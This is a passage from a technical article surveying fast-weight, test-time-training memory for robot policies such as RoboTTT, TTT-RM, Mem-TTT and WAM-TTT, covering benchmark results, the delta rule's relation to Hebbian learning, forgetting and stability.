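| GR00T N1.7 with Gated DeltaNet | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| GR00T N1.7 with one past frame | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

The average scores of 79% and 42% are higher than these success rates because they count partial progress. Gated DeltaNet, a simpler memory that also has a fixed size, averaged 56%. It is the fairer comparison because its layers went through the same extra pretraining as RoboTTT's, so the gain from RoboTTT's design is closer to 23 points than to 37.

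The policies without a long memory confused stages that looked alike. If the drill missed the roof screw, they went on to the next stage as though they had succeeded, while RoboTTT raised the arm and tried again. After watching a person assemble an unfamiliar circuit, RoboTTT built it in 6 of 10 trials, and Gated DeltaNet failed in all 10.

In another test, a person removed the car's roof or tire after the robot had installed it. RoboTTT put the part back in 33 of 40 trials, Gated DeltaNet in 31 and the original GR00T in 21. The training data included half an hour of such interruptions, so this was not an out-of-distribution test.

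RoboTTT performed much better when pretrained on longer histories. Before extra training on human corrections, it averaged 71.5% when pretrained on histories of 8,000 steps but only 43.9% with histories of 1,000, slightly below the 45.6% that GR00T reached with a single past frame. Adding fast weights evidently did not help much until the outer loop had trained them on long histories.

The human corrections came from 100 runs on the toy car in which a person took over whenever the robot went wrong. Standard DAgger discards the robot's mistakes, but Jiang and colleagues used them, along with the corrections, to update the fast weights. They computed the loss only on the corrections, so the policy could learn which correction follows which mistake. This raised RoboTTT's score on the car by 36% relative to its earlier score, while standard DAgger raised the scores of RoboTTT and Gated DeltaNet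 by 13% on average.

### The link to Hebbian learning

The inner loop is closely related to a Hebbian rule if the memory is linear, so that f_W(k) = Wk. With a factor of ½ in front of the loss, which only rescales η, the gradient is (Wk − v)kᵀ. One step of gradient descent therefore adds

ΔW = η (v − Wk) kᵀ

For a single connection from input j to output i, this is

Δw_ij = η (v_i − (Wk)_i) k_j

If all the weights are zero, so is Wk, and the change is η v_i k_j. This is the Hebbian product of the activities at the two ends of the connection, if v_i counts as the activity of the receiving unit. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) traces memories built from such products back to Hebb's 1949 rule.

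The two rules differ after the first write because the gradient step, known as the delta rule, subtracts what the memory already returns from the new value and stores only the difference. Suppose a camera shows the same scene ten times, with a key of length 1, a value of 1 and η = 0.5. A purely Hebbian memory adds 0.5 each time and returns 5 after the tenth write. The delta rule halves the remaining error each time, so the memory returns 0.999. According to *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), researchers adopted the delta rule because memories that only add have a capacity problem.

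Gated DeltaNet also uses a form of the delta rule. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) notes that this rule follows from a regression problem and that each update is a gradient step on it, although Jiang and colleagues describe Gated DeltaNet as working without gradient descent during operation. RoboTTT is more likely distinguished by its nonlinear memory (a two-layer network) and its learned starting weights than by its use of gradient descent. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the two layers with a linear one, the score on the toy car fell by 27%.

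The second layer also makes the update less like Hebb's rule. The gradient for a connection in the first layer depends on the output errors and the second layer's weights, so the change no longer depends only on the two units that the connection joins. The fast weights also do not start from zero.

The link between these robot systems and synapses is therefore mathematical. Jiang and colleagues justify fast weights by their capacity and constant computing requirements, not by biology. *WAM-TTT* (2026), a robot system that learns from videos of people, calls the linear case a "Hebbian / outer-product memory", but uses the term to explain how such a memory resembles the attention mechanism in transformers.

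Money, Penchala and colleagues (2026) compare the fast weights in *Where to Bind Matters* to synapses that form quick, temporary associations while slower changes preserve older knowledge. They added Hebbian modules to networks that recognize handwritten characters from one example. The best version was 96.2% accurate, 0.3 percentage points more than the same network without the module. The network erases its fast weights before each new set of characters, whereas the slower changes in the biological comparison make some memories last.

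### How fast weights forget

The delta rule is the same formula that trained the two-weight controller, with the key as the input and the value as the target. Fast weights can therefore forget in the same way within a single task.

Take a linear memory with η = 0.5 and weights (0, 0). The first key is (1, 0) and its value is 1. After one write the weights are (0.5, 0), and the memory returns 0.5 for the first key, halfway to the target. The second key is (0.8, 0.6), and its value is −1. Both keys have length 1, and their overlap, or dot product, is 0.8. The memory already returns 0.4 for the second key, so the error is −1.4, and the write adds half of that times the key:

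(0.5, 0) − 0.7 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.06, −0.42)

The memory now returns −0.06 for the first key instead of 0.5, so one write has erased the first value. A purely Hebbian write would have left 0.1. The delta rule handles repeated scenes better, but it does more damage here.

Keys at right angles to one another do not interfere, and the outer loop can learn to give important events well-separated keys. But if each key has 100 numbers, at most 100 keys can all be at right angles to one another, and a five-minute task at 30 steps per second produces 9,000 keys. A linear memory will therefore inevitably overwrite some information, and training can only influence which information is lost.

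### Storing what the robot cannot otherwise recover

Much of what a robot has seen is still visible or easy to infer, so storing it wastes space. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies*, reserve the fast weights for the rest. Their method, TTT-RM, starts with a policy that keeps a limited bank of past images or image fragments. It adds fast weights as follows:

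1. Train a separate network, the history decoder, to reconstruct features of past images from the current view and the bank.
2. Subtract the reconstruction ŷ from the true features y. The residual, r = y − ŷ, is what the robot could not have recovered.
3. Train the slow weights so that what the policy reads from the fast weights matches r.

The decoder is needed only during training. During operation, the fast weights still process every image, but training has shaped them so that the policy retrieves from them mainly information that is not available elsewhere.

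Wang and colleagues tested the method with π0.5 on RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tasks that require memory, such as counting and remembering where an object went. The average success rate without memory was 18.4%. With fast weights alone, it was 17.5% or 21.9%, depending on how they were connected to the policy. With image banks alone, it ranged from 30.9% to 42.8%. Adding TTT-RM to the banks raised each of these rates by 2.2 to 7.1 percentage points, so most of the improvement over the policy without memory came from the banks.

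The gains were larger on a real one-armed robot. Over 20 trials per task, the average progress score was 10 points higher than the best alternative's for putting a pen in a drawer, and 26.5 points higher for both picking up a requested number of pens and stowing objects in an eight-stage task. Wang and colleagues also built their own version of RoboTTT, which did about as well as the policy without memory and sometimes worse.

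*M²AdaptVLA* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a robot entering the passcode of a safe. A version modeled on RoboTTT completed 12.7% of the key presses, compared with 34.0% for a version with a bank of recent frames. The robot often missed the small keys, perhaps because mixing the memory into the current view blurred the details it needed to aim. Storing each frame together with a readout from the fast weights raised the figure to 69.7%.

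These results cast some doubt on whether RoboTTT's gains carry over to other robots and models, but they do not contradict the original study. Wang and colleagues had only about an hour of demonstrations per task, and Tan and colleagues trained on at most 63 decisions at a time. Jiang and colleagues had themselves found little benefit after pretraining on short histories.

### More updates than in training

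Fast weights can also become unstable when a robot runs for longer than the sequences it was trained on. In the linear memory, a write multiplies the error for its own key by 1 − η|k|². The error halves when η|k|² = 0.5, but when η|k|² = 2.5 the factor is −1.5, so the error changes sign and grows by half.

Ye, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Mem-TTT*, found that the equivalent of η|k|² had a median above 2 in memories they had trained on robot images. They suggest that the steps have to be large because a memory may have only one chance to store a brief event, such as a glimpse of an object before a lid closes. The memories were stable over the four writes used in training. Over 128 writes, however, small differences in the starting weights grew about 21-fold on one set of tasks and 160-fold on another, and the memory reconstructed early events less accurately than it had with nothing written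 to it.

These figures suggest that training on short sequences is not enough for a robot that will run much longer. They do not show that RoboTTT is unstable, because it trains on thousands of steps, and running a memory for 32 times its training length is a harsh test.

Mem-TTT avoids long chains of writes. After every four writes, it reads out and stores a summary, then discards the changed weights. Another fast-weight network merges four summaries into one that covers 16 writes, and four of those into one that covers 64. Information from the first of 64 writes then passes through at most 12 updates instead of 64.

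Ye and colleagues also changed the outer loop so that it trains the memory to reproduce what the camera saw, or what the robot did, at a given time, instead of rewarding good actions. In one comparison, a memory trained this way identified the right past moment from a pool of 512 in 16.8% of cases. The figure was 5.2% for a memory trained to predict actions and 7.2% for an untrained one.

Mem-TTT raised the success rate of GR00T N1.7 on RMBench, a set of nine simulated two-armed tasks that require memory, from 23.4% to 79.9%. A version without the merged summaries reached 30.1%. On a physical robot with two five-fingered hands, Mem-TTT raised average success from 33.5% to 77.8% on four tasks, including counting button presses and remembering which object was inside a closed box.

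The robot relied on these memories. When Ye and colleagues gave it summaries from an unrelated simulated attempt, it moved smoothly toward that attempt's target. But the robot's long-term memory consists of stored summaries, not weights that keep changing. A policy with an image bank still did better on RoboMME, scoring 44.5% against 34.7% for Mem-TTT, although the vision-language model in the image-bank policy had also been retrained. The image bank's lead was widest on tasks that involve copying a demonstration video, where a robot must remember many separate moments in order.

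### Learning from videos of people

WAM-TTT changes its fast weights before an attempt and keeps them fixed while the robot works. It uses a world-action model, which predicts upcoming video along with the robot's actions. A person films the task from their own point of view, and one gradient step adjusts the fast weights to better predict that video and recall its keys and values.

The tests used three types of robot and nine tasks, such as clearing a table and flipping a steak. In homes where the robots had not trained, WAM-TTT had an average progress score of 46.2%, compared with 32.5% for the original model. Supplying the same videos as extra input, without changing any weights, gave a score of 7.1%, but the model had not learned to use such input in pretraining. A stronger version of this approach scored 50.0% on one task, compared with 66.7% for WAM-TTT.

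Training used 2,286 pairs of human and robot episodes that covered the same nine tasks, and people had recorded the human episodes in the homes later used for testing, so those homes were not entirely unfamiliar. WAM-TTT therefore shows that a robot can use human video to adapt to a new place, but it gives weaker evidence that a robot can learn a new task this way. An ablation suggests that the update itself helped. Without it, progress fell from 100% to 40% on clearing a table and from 88.9% to 74.1% on swapping objects, over ten trials each.

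### Changed physics

The homes differed in lighting, table height and objects. Tan and colleagues came closest to testing changed physics when they had M²AdaptVLA wipe a whiteboard that they had raised, or flipped and tilted. These changes altered the force with which the same stroke pressed the eraser against the board.

The robot adapted by predicting the forces at its wrists and using the prediction error to update LoRA adapters. Its fast weights stored only what the cameras saw, so the adjustment to the new forces came from the adapters. With the adapters frozen, the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on the raised board and 16 of 20 on the tilted one. When the adapters were updated, it succeeded in 20 and 19. The five extra successes are encouraging but could be partly due to chance.

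When Tan and colleagues updated adapters in all 24 layers instead of the first four, success on the raised board fell to 16 of 20 trials, below the frozen policy's rate. A drop of two trials is too small to establish harm, but Zhang and colleagues worried that gradient updates during operation could cause this kind of outcome.

RoboTTT might be able to adapt to a heavy load or a weak motor, since its fast weights receive both the robot's actions and what followed. RMA adapts to such changes with its weights frozen, but no one has compared the two on a robot whose physics had changed.

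### Memory without a lasting skill

RoboTTT, TTT-RM and Mem-TTT all reset their fast weights at the start of each attempt. If RoboTTT builds an unfamiliar circuit after processing a video, it has to process the video again before the next attempt. The reset also prevents a bad update from damaging later attempts.

Learning a lasting skill would require training the slow weights again, with the usual risk of catastrophic forgetting. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned all of RoboTTT's parameters for each assembly task and did not report whether a model trained on one task could still do another. Fast weights offer no obvious protection against forgetting, because new training also changes the slow weights that create and read the memories.

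An engineer could instead save the fast weights. WAM-TTT comes closest to this, because its fast weights stay fixed after the robot has processed a video and could be reloaded later. Each task or home could have its own saved set, like CLARE's adapters. Updating one set on a second video could overwrite what it learned from the first, but the *WAM-TTT* experiments did not test this.
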